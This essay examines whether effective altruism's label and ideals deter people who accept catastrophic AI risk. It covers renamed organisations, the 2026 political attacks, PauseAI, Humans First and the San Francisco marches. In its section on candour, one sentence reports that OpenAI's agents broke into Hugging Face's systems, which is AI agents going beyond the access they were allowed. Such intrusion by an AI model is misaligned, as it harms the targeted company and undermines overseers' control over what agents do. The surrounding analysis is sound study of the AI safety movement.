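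Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Amodei had a commercial interest as well, since Anthropic's newly listed shares were falling that day. A competitor's criticism may be true, but the competitor's motives make it poor evidence that the ideal repels people. Castro pointed out that Altman's stated position was close to Amodei's, and Altman had called for human control at the United Nations in September, well before the quarrel.

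Hendrycks and Williams fear that the effective altruism movement will give in to AI. The Trump administration instead thinks the movement is too afraid of AI, and has attacked it for spreading "doom", as Forlini (2026) describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had no company to promote, opposed handover. He thought most AI companies had no better plan, even though they knew people didn't want it. The only better alternative he knew of was not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, a newcomer who dislikes handover has no reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, and a strong reason to join people who want to stop both.

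None of these critics is known to have given up on AI risk because of succession. Hendrycks runs his own organisation, Williams posts on LessWrong, and Teslo wanted more people to join the debate. People who quietly stayed away would be harder to find. One forum commenter was sceptical of impartial altruism and declined to call himself an effective altruist. He was wary of making the movement the hub for work on a good transition to advanced AI, and worried that people would think they had to be especially altruistic to find the problem interesting.

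## Organisations that drop the effective altruism label

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, many effective altruists began calling themselves "EA adjacent" or avoided the subject. Some organisations took neutral names or stopped mentioning the movement on their websites. If the label itself puts off people who accept the case for catastrophic AI risk, dropping it should bring some of them in, and it is easier than rewriting a syllabus or changing a social scene. However, nearly everyone who has written about the change was already an insider. Their accounts are good evidence of how the label hurts people already associated with it, but much weaker evidence of its effect on newcomers.

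### Why people stopped using the name

The obvious reason to drop the label is embarrassment. Sam Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's most famous member, and his fraud conviction damaged its reputation. This gave even people whose beliefs hadn't changed a reason to be vague about them. The surveys showed that many members gave up the name but went on promoting the movement's work.

*EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* attributes the habit of avoiding the label to the shock of FTX's collapse, but its readers suggested other reasons. One had dropped the label after raising a concern with several prominent members and getting a weak response. They also said that calling yourself an effective altruist is like telling someone who only knows about Mormons that you are a Christian. Another reader thought people wanted to seem impartial, since a Yankees fan who predicts a Yankees win persuades fewer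 people than someone who just follows baseball. A third admitted it was hard to tell strategy from worry about jobs and status.

One reader, who became interested in the movement well after FTX collapsed and agreed with many of its core principles, said at a first meetup that they would "never call myself an EA or rationalist publicly". They expected outsiders to associate the label with someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech or finance. They objected to the culture rather than the ideas, but this did not stop them from attending the meetup, and they did not mention AI.

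In a separate discussion, an AI safety researcher, a vegan who once identified as an effective altruist, said they had stopped because of philosophical disagreements, not because of FTX or public relations. They were still grateful to the movement's donors for paying for their research. Like Vanessa, they take the danger seriously and work on it despite rejecting some of the philosophy.

Neel Nanda also rejects longtermism but has kept the label, and he made a point of saying in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he was an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent". Since others have dropped the label but kept the philosophy, a change of label alone is poor evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

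The Center on Long-Term Risk had already dropped the Effective Altruism Foundation brand before FTX collapsed. One reader welcomed the change because effective altruism and longtermism could then attract newcomers independently of each other. Other organisations changed their names as their work shifted to AI. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which used to fund doctoral students from many fields, is now called Forethought and studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. A member of the movement who works on other problems cited this change as an example of why effective altruism had become less useful to people like them, which is the reverse of the pattern this report examines.

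Each person who drops the label makes it a little harder for the rest to keep using it. Suppose 20 of 100 members hold views that outsiders find strange, and 50 of the other 80 stop using the name. The share with strange views rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody's views have changed. One forum commenter feared this effect, calling it "evaporative cooling". The movement has grown anyway. The Centre for Effective Altruism never changed its name, and its *Building sustainable momentum* reports that growth in engagement in 2025 was at least twice the centre's target, without extra spending. Those figures cover every cause, so they don't show whether people worried about AI stayed away.

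### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

The best-known name change came on 18 November 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Because it had already removed "longtermism" from its team names, observers could easily assume that it was now trying to distance itself from effective altruism.

Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for changing its name were different. According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it had operated for most of its history as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It now wanted to work with many donors, but outsiders still treated the two organisations as one. Journalists had also mistaken it for part of OpenAI, and potential grantees had mistaken it for part of the Open Society Foundations. The word "Open" in its old name no longer fitted either, because the organisation had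 once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and had since found this impractical.

Coefficient Giving's work with other donors fits this explanation. In a companion essay, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 by mid-November. It also turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. The name "Coefficient" would also be an odd way to hide a link to effective altruism, since the organisation chose it partly because it contains "efficient".

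Neither announcement mentions effective altruism, though. An organisation looking for new donors had a reason to leave it out, whatever its main motive for the change. Even so, Vox's *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025) described the funder as "inescapably associated with" the movement.

### What to keep when the name goes

80,000 Hours has made AI its focus, so it could have dropped effective altruism altogether. Arden Koehler, who directs its web programme, argued against doing so in a September 2025 memo, *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*. She wrote it in a personal capacity, but it reflects how her team works.

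Koehler argues that nobody has a proven method for making advanced AI go well that could be scaled up with more people and money, so those involved have to keep rethinking what they do. Many of their decisions will also raise moral questions that common sense doesn't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights. And because AI attracts so much money and power, people need a community that rewards them for doing the right thing when something else would pay better. She thinks effective altruism meets these needs imperfectly but better than any alternative.

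She considered several alternatives. The rationalists are flexible and already focused on AI, but they care more about accurate beliefs than about doing good. A new movement devoted to AI would take too long to build and would probably fail. The AI safety community outside effective altruism and rationalism is professional and practical, but in her view it avoids large moral questions. She cited its "uneasy relationship" with the question of whether AI systems should someday take over, if that could conflict with human welfare.

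Hendrycks and Williams would see that unease as a point in the community's favour. Koehler wants people to be able to consider AI succession, though she doesn't argue for it, and this gives someone who finds the idea repugnant a reason to stay away. Her memo makes a good case that effective altruist ideas are useful, but it doesn't estimate how many people they put off.

Her readers disagreed about the evidence. Eli Rose, who funded recruitment into both AI safety and effective altruism at Open Philanthropy, thought effective altruists still outperformed others person for person, for example at founding research agendas. Another reader listed 13 leading figures in AI safety who had used the movement's forum and seemed to share its values, though some would reject the label. David T replied that this was to be expected, because safety institutes are a small niche, the movement steers its own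 people into them, and anyone with a broader interest in AI can find well-paid work where no interviewer will check whether they share the movement's outlook. If he is right, the list doesn't show who would have been good at the work, because it includes only people who got in.

Another forum essay, about the danger of losing effective altruism's purpose, comes closer to a compromise. Its author accepts that the label makes broad alliances harder and that nobody is obliged to mention it, but objects to former members openly disparaging the movement. The essay argues that intelligent outsiders will connect effective altruism with a particular view of AI risk anyway, so people who disparage the movement also disparage the cause they care about.

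The same author worries that people who hide their aims may eventually forget them. The essay opens with a fictionalised account of a retreat held by a local group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four of the 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, while the author would once have expected about 70%. A newcomer who cares about AI and eats meat might find that a relief. The author also gives a more troubling example, in which several people who had completed a BlueDot course seemed unaware that anyone was concerned about existential risk. A summary in the course materials had covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving vehicles before reaching what the author considered the real dangers. If this is common, some programmes have removed the core claim along with the ideals bundled with it. However, this evidence comes from only a few conversations, and BlueDot has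 trained thousands of people.

Holly Elmore takes a harder line. She left effective altruism to work on PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. She argues that members who constantly have to distinguish themselves from other effective altruists should consider whether the label describes them at all. In her view, a core group of leaders and funders decides what it means, and anyone who enjoys the benefits of membership shares responsibility for the group's conduct. She thinks people can keep their friends and online discussions without the name, but that it is harder to keep taking the movement's money, because accepting it creates a bond.

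Elmore left mainly because of the movement's closeness to AI companies. In her reply to Koehler, she called its AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". She is one of the clearer cases so far of someone who accepts the danger but left the community, though she didn't leave over utilitarianism or shrimp welfare. She still endorses the movement's principles, and she commented on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* that she always explains her connection to the movement when people ask.

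### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes what Trump and members of his administration said that week. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said groups linked to the movement were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

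The following week a memo by an outside adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also brought up veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds.

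The core claim requires none of these things, but the memo made the warning about AI look like a sign of group membership. A political opponent did this deliberately, for an audience that had mostly never met an effective altruist.

The memo also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, under the heading "The Anthropic knot". Neither of them identifies as an effective altruist, and their company had been keeping its distance for some time. Disowning the label did not keep them out of the memo, but Anthropic would probably have been a target anyway. It had already fallen out with the administration, and sources told Axios that Trump's allies saw Dario Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his warnings about AI.

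Smaller organisations came under scrutiny too. In October the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a hostile investigation of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies called for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped with the letter, and neither has effective altruism in its name. The investigation linked Encode to the movement through its donors, and Guidelight through its leaders' careers and political donations. One of those leaders, Page Hedley, had held an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoken at its San Francisco conference in 2016.

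Hedley's talk is a real connection, but some of the other links are much weaker. The article also pointed out that he had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. But he held that job in 2024 and 2025, after FTX's collapse in 2022. The other leader, Steven Adler, had given to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic, but that donation is hardly evidence of his moral philosophy. None of these links proves that effective altruists planned the letter, or that the signatories were wrong about AI.

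Coefficient Giving's new name didn't hide its past either, since Scribner gave the old one as well. Criticism also came from the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) mocked the administration, but the magazine wrote in the subheading that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement to justify hoarding wealth. The magazine put a photograph of the rationalist Eliezer Yudkowsky at the top, overlooking the distinctions on Bowman's map.

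Names may still make a difference. Reporters write about the links they find, and nobody has counted the groups that avoided attention because their names were neutral. A neutral name might also make a student more willing to attend a meeting, even if it doesn't fool a political adviser.

It is also unclear whether the attacks changed what people think of AI. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that anti-AI sentiment had grown since the campaign began. But her article appeared only about a week after the first post, too soon to measure the campaign's effect. The philosopher Peter Singer openly defended the movement in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), citing a report in *The Economist* that most people familiar with its ideas support it. However, people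 who choose to learn about a movement may like it more than others would.

Olvera complained that much of the movement had stayed silent. She also thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement in practice, because many people now join out of concern about AI. Yet she reports that many of those she knows would rather not be called "AI safety" either. They work on computer chips, cybersecurity or export controls, and don't want outsiders to assume they think AI will kill everyone.

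### What newcomers should be told

Anthropic's leaders had trouble over the label well before the White House memo. In a 2025 *Wired* interview, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and had the impression that the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said the company had some effective altruists but that it was "not a theme".

In a reply titled *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, the pseudonymous forum member burner2 (2025) noted that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and Askell the 67th. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism also sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over Anthropic. burner2 didn't mind that the Amodeis rejected the label, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the ties were weak, and was less willing to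 trust the company on higher-stakes matters as a result.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist agreed that the quotations gave a misleading picture, but pointed out that almost anyone looks bad when a journalist picks out their worst remarks. Others disagreed about whether evasion works. One commenter said that people should be candid because hardly anyone outside the movement cares about it. Nanda replied that many people in Silicon Valley's AI industry have a negative view of the movement. The attacks of 2026 have since strengthened his argument, but they also make evasion more likely to be discovered, which is a reason for candour.

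Suppose 100 people who accept the case for catastrophic AI risk join a course. If the organisers mention their ties to effective altruism at the start, 10 people leave. If they don't, nobody leaves at first, but 40 leave if the ties come out later, because they feel misled. The organisers then lose more people on average by keeping quiet if the chance of discovery is above 25% (10 ÷ 40). These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. For prominent organisations, the chance of discovery is probably higher than 25%, because student journalists now look up ten-year-old conference talks.

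Candour would matter even if silence kept more people, because newcomers need some facts to judge how far to trust what they hear. Funding is the clearest example. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Moskovitz, also has a stake in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The investigation may have been entirely fair, but its readers would want to know about these financial ties.

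A commenter called Jason thought that effective altruists' hopes for money from Anthropic shares would make outsiders wonder whether the whole movement goes easy on Anthropic and hard on OpenAI. The movement would then have to prove its independence, which is difficult in such a technical field.

Newcomers don't need to know about an organiser's love life or religious views, which are private. Ben West said that some candidates he had wanted to hire for leadership positions had declined partly because they didn't want forum members criticising their personal lives. But the organisation's funders, the origins of its reading list and any hope that participants will take particular jobs are not private matters.

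An introductory course could disclose its ties to effective altruism in a few sentences. It could say, if both are true, that effective altruists wrote much of the reading and that effective altruist donors pay for the venue. It could add that participants can take AI risk seriously without sharing the donors' ethics. That would address the suspicion of a hidden agenda and correct the mistaken belief that the case for AI risk depends on longtermism.

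Newcomers who want to check who funds a group depend on what funders publish. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it also replaced its single grants database with separate sets of featured grants for each fund. It presented this as part of making its website easier to navigate, and each fund's page now names the donors who agree to be listed. But a student who wants to know whether Coefficient Giving supports her local AI safety group needs a complete list, because the featured grants may not include one to that group.

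## Campaigns built for people outside the community

Courses and student groups mostly reach people who are already looking to get into AI safety. Other groups warn the public directly through marches, podcasts and short videos, so a newcomer can hear the core claim without reading Bostrom or joining the community in Berkeley. These groups count marchers and subscribers, but none seems to ask whether people had met the AI safety community before and disliked it. Many of their recruits have other worries about AI, so the counts are weak evidence about people who accept the core claim but avoid the community.

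### What PauseAI, GuardRail Now and Frame ask of newcomers

PauseAI started in 2023 as an online chat server and wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people can do it safely and under democratic control. Newcomers have to share that demand but can have different reasons for it. In its statement of values, PauseAI welcomes people worried about extinction, cybersecurity or democracy. It rules out party politics and lets members use AI, because it doesn't want "purity spirals". PauseAI's *Growth strategy* says that people join by filling in a form and that regular volunteers also sign an agreement.

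In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, report that PauseAI has groups in more than 15 countries and that about 200 people apply to volunteer each month. The French branch has more than 100 paying members, which is a better sign of commitment than the more than 1,500 people on PauseAI's chat server, which is free to join.

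A maths teacher who helped found PauseAI's Australian branch said that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. He had no political connections when he began writing to politicians about AI, so he is the kind of outsider these campaigns hope to recruit. But PauseAI also recruits from within the community, and in Germany it finds some of its local leaders by approaching effective altruism and AI safety groups.

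PauseAI also wants its members to make friends and feel at home, so it could develop a social scene with its own customs. da Rui and Fournes think personal ties are necessary. They cite a study of applicants to Freedom Summer, all of whom believed in the cause. The main differences were that those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. If that holds for AI, a campaign needs friendships much more than it needs longtermism.

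Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who publicly says that working for AI companies is wrong. In the discussion of da Rui and Fournes's essay, one commenter said he would never give PauseAI US money while she was there, because of what he considered her personal attacks on him and others in AI safety. Another found much of her writing appealing and liked that her thinking was independent of effective altruism. Her condemnation of company staff is also a bundled ideal, since a person can accept the core claim and still think a safety job at Anthropic is worthwhile.

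GuardRail Now asks for less, since anyone can watch its podcasts and videos without agreeing to anything. John Sherman, a former television producer from Baltimore, runs it and makes them through its AI Risk Network, which is openly about extinction. GuardRail Now's mission statement on the donation site Every.org refers to "[e]very child, every family, every life" (GuardRailNow), much like the short pitch that Nanda recommended. Sherman's first podcast gained over 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. Subscribers don't necessarily donate, though. One of his fundraising pages, *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, shows $250 raised towards a goal of $300,000.

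The Frame Fellowship trains people who make videos and other content about AI safety. It chose 11 fellows from over 150 applicants for its first round in early 2026 (*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*). The second round had 14 fellows, and past involvement in AI safety was one of the things the organisers considered (*Meet the Fellows*). Co-founder Akshyae Singh describes the fellows as filmmakers, former journalists, popular online creators and safety researchers who had turned to making content. They spend eight weeks in San Francisco, with housing and meals provided. Effective altruism's opportunities board lists the fellowship as a route to more engagement with the movement (*The Frame Fellowship*). The fellows therefore get a close look at the community, even if their audience is the general public.

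### Humans First and the appeal to conservatives

Humans First began as an attempt to unite left and right. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Hendrycks's nonprofit, helped set it up in January 2026 and lent it money. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led its left coalition, and Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who had helped organise the rally before the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, led its right coalition.

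A month after a joint meeting in a New York church hall, Humans First became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Kremer said left and right worked too differently to share a group. McCoy helped separate the left coalition and then departed. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had summed up his views on AI as "Humans First" in 2025, left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan.

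Kremer told the Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves. Her case for regulating AI also draws on loyalty to Trump and anger at the technology companies that banned him and, in her view, silenced people who questioned the official account of COVID. It leaves out future generations and the theory of superintelligence. Still, in May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed the group's letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. That measure could reduce the risk of catastrophe whatever their reasons for supporting it.

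Allen told Transformer that transhumanism should concern Christians because it implies that human inventions can supersede God's creation. He also doubts that AI will lead to collective ruin, so he rejects part of the core claim as well as transhumanism, which Gebru and Torres attack from the left. In March 2026, faith groups joined conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive organisations in issuing a declaration of "pro-human" principles. Hardin (2026) announced it in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned on catastrophic risks.

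These additions put off other people. Renee Spaziani helped organise a summer protest with Humans First against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Some progressives emailed her beforehand, worried that the group also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. Spitfire News questioned a Humans First organiser's praise for Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had suggested that a child-safety bill would limit what children could read online about LGBTQ people.

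Some conservatives called the group a front for effective altruists because Moskovitz's philanthropy had given more than $10.5 million to CAIS, whose loan the group had not yet repaid. Kremer replied that she had never taken Moskovitz's money and hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier.

There seems to be no public count of Humans First's members. More than 30 people, including Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, came to the Kenilworth protest despite wildfire smoke and heavy rain. They had come to stop a data centre, and most of those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

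### The March 2026 protest in San Francisco

On Saturday 21 March, a group called Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and xAI's. Its one demand was that each company's chief executive publicly commit to pausing work on more powerful AI if every other major company did the same. A marcher could support this demand while rejecting every other ideal associated with AI safety.

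Estimates of the turnout varied. Campbell's local television report, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026), described dozens of people outside Anthropic. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, counted nearly 200 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026). One of the speakers estimated about 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Campbell may have described only the start of the march, and the true figure was probably between 100 and 200.

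Transformer described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white. Many of their signs would have puzzled a passer-by:

- "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER" adapts a line from the science fiction novel *Dune* to the chips that run AI.
- "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID" alludes to OpenAI's board, which said when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 that he had not been consistently candid.
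- "you wouldn't download the torment nexus" refers to an online joke about companies that build the very thing a novelist warned against.
- "Blunt comms on x-risk are good*" takes a side in the community's own debate about how to talk to the public.

The speaker thought most of the marchers already believed that AI was quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone, and that nearly all had come because they knew someone else who was going. Most had not been to earlier protests, such as PauseAI's. So the march drew new protesters, but few from outside the community. A simple demand wasn't enough to bring in strangers, because people were still being invited by friends.

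The next march, on 11 July, was larger. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) shows hundreds of people, with plainer banners such as "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE". The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined because he admired the precise demand, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Trazzi (2026) quoted Scott Alexander's estimate, apparently of the same march, that participants were "half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups". If about 300 people came and Alexander was right, the number of insiders had hardly changed since March, and nearly all the growth came from people with other concerns.

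Turnout has not grown steadily. In September, Trazzi gave about two days' notice of a Thursday morning rally, and *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people attended. The largest of these protests with a fairly precise count was in London in February, when PauseAI and other groups gathered more than 300 people (PauseAI, 2026).

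| Protest in 2026 | Reported turnout | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| London, 28 February | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Dozens | Campbell |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Nearly 200 | exchange4media |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Hundreds | Hunter |
| Kenilworth, summer | More than 30 | Transformer |
| San Francisco, 17 September | About two dozen | Torrez |

### Who is missing

It is odd for the AI safety community to be mostly male if women worry more about AI. According to Transformer, a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to mobilise the public on AI, found that women were more than twice as concerned as men. Existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Seismic surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, according to the press release for its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025).

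Other polls suggest a smaller gap between women and men. In a March survey of Americans by Blue Rose Research (2026), 43% of women and 39% of men were pessimistic, making women about 1.1 times as likely to be pessimistic. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that in some of the countries it polled, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI. Seismic's ratio could still be right if it counts only the most worried people. For example, 10% of women and 5% of men could be extremely worried even if the averages were close. Concluding that women are somewhat more worried than men is safer than concluding that they are twice as worried.

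People can take existential risk seriously and still rank it below more immediate worries, such as losing a job this year. In the *Politico* poll that Forlini cited, most Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The low ranking may be out of date, since public concern about AI is now widespread. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration.

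Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and don't see a role for themselves. Two of the four authors work for Seismic, which has an interest in finding messages that work better. If the paper is right, many people stay away because talk of extinction itself doesn't move them, and a campaign without longtermism or effective altruism would not bring them in.

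Transformer also names people already affected by AI who are largely absent from the community, including graduates struggling to find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi. McCoy argues that campaigns should put such people at the centre because they will fight hardest. But they may be absent because their worries about AI differ from the community's. None of these polls identifies women who accept the case for catastrophic AI risk but stay away because the community is mostly male.

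### Whether to join with other causes

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI, opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that a campaign that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk, the concern it ought to keep. Child-safety laws or limits on data centres can attract supporters without being good policy. He thinks AI safety's main strengths are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Accepting the case for catastrophic AI risk requires neither veganism nor opposition to data centres, so such a movement would replace one set of unrelated views with another.

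The London march shows that the new bundle can put people off too. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is an account of the march by a first-time protester who believes that everyone will die if AI companies build superintelligence. The protester liked chanting "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but disliked the ideals of the anti-corporate left on display, including speeches against monopolies and nuclear-powered data centres, and a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement. The protester still felt positive about PauseAI, but would probably skip another march that it organised with a group they disliked.

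Accounts of the discussion after the march differ. According to da Rui and Fournes, people who had come because of AI's present harms decided by themselves to demand a pause. The first-time protester remembered that extinction was the first item in a long list, and that one table agreed only that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. Both accounts could be true, because people can want a pause for many reasons. But allies who want one mainly to protect jobs might drop the demand if a government guaranteed their incomes, even though the risk of extinction would be just as high.

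McCoy called Leicht's view "anti-politics". He said that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that the groups that organise voters will shape them. The industry has far more money than the AI safety community, which therefore needs allies with power of their own. He traces job losses, surveillance and data centres to the same cause, a small group of unaccountable investors and executives. That explains only part of the case for catastrophic risk, since a publicly owned and democratically supervised AI could also escape control.

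Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that subject. He imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the school and a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT. He wants campaigners to approach such people through the worries they already have, and to train ordinary people to talk to their neighbours. He responded to insiders who dislike this by saying that their own approach had left them stuck.

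The example of Humans First partly supports both sides. Soon after CAIS helped create the group, it was protesting against a single data centre with people who had hardly heard of Humans First, as Leicht would predict. But the group also asked Trump to vet the most powerful models. Allies can apparently help with a measure against catastrophic risk without sharing the fear behind it, as long as somebody keeps asking for that measure.

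To prevent drift, PauseAI bars its national groups from contradicting its founding documents, and the global organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. One of its campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", starts with employment and leads to extinction. The Australian branch similarly answers questions about data centres and then returns to extinction. A commenter who had seen PauseAI in Britain thought it was much worse at staying on the subject, so the rules may work better in some countries than in others.

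Other campaigners combine the subjects from the start. *Announcing Humans in Control* describes a group, open to people of any political party, that discusses jobs, scams and child safety alongside catastrophic risk. A small volunteer project tells recruits in *Get Involved* that they don't have to be convinced about existential risk. That removes one barrier to joining, but its volunteers may be unable to explain why the subject is urgent.

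A related worry is that support from one party will turn the other against AI safety. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the LessWrong user garrison (2026) argued that this is unlikely for a cause that is already popular, because adopting it makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. For example, when the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him about the cameras. garrison therefore wants support for groups on both sides.

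The examples show that polarisation isn't inevitable, but garrison picked cases that fit the argument. Background checks for gun buyers are popular with voters of both parties but still divide Congress. The Kenilworth protest is mixed evidence, because Humans First's politics worried some progressives but people of all parties marched. Most of the marchers knew too little about Humans First to object to it, and that may change if the group becomes famous.

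### Sherman at the Center for AI Safety

Sherman knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in TIME, which predicted that an AI that was too powerful would kill everyone on Earth. CAIS later hired Sherman, who had won major journalism awards, as its director of public engagement. It wanted podcasts that used humour and appealed to parental instinct to reach people far from universities and government.

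CAIS parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him. Transformer reported that clips had surfaced of him telling his podcast audience that the right response to the AI race would be to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". CAIS said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it learned of the danger.

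Sherman had accepted the core claim without adopting the community's habits, such as careful speech. In *How to discuss AI Risks*, the Center for AI Safety advises people to avoid jargon and talk personally, which he did well, but also to avoid hyperbole. Some of the field's caution can sound cold to outsiders, and a campaign may have to give it up to be heard. But most people outside the community would also expect an employer to enforce the rule against talk of burning down laboratories.

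That rule came to look more important in April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and many people in AI safety condemned the attack, while some social media users with no apparent link to the field cheered. PauseAI accepts nearly any reason for joining, but it now treats non-violence as a fixed principle and refuses to ally with anyone who advocates violence.
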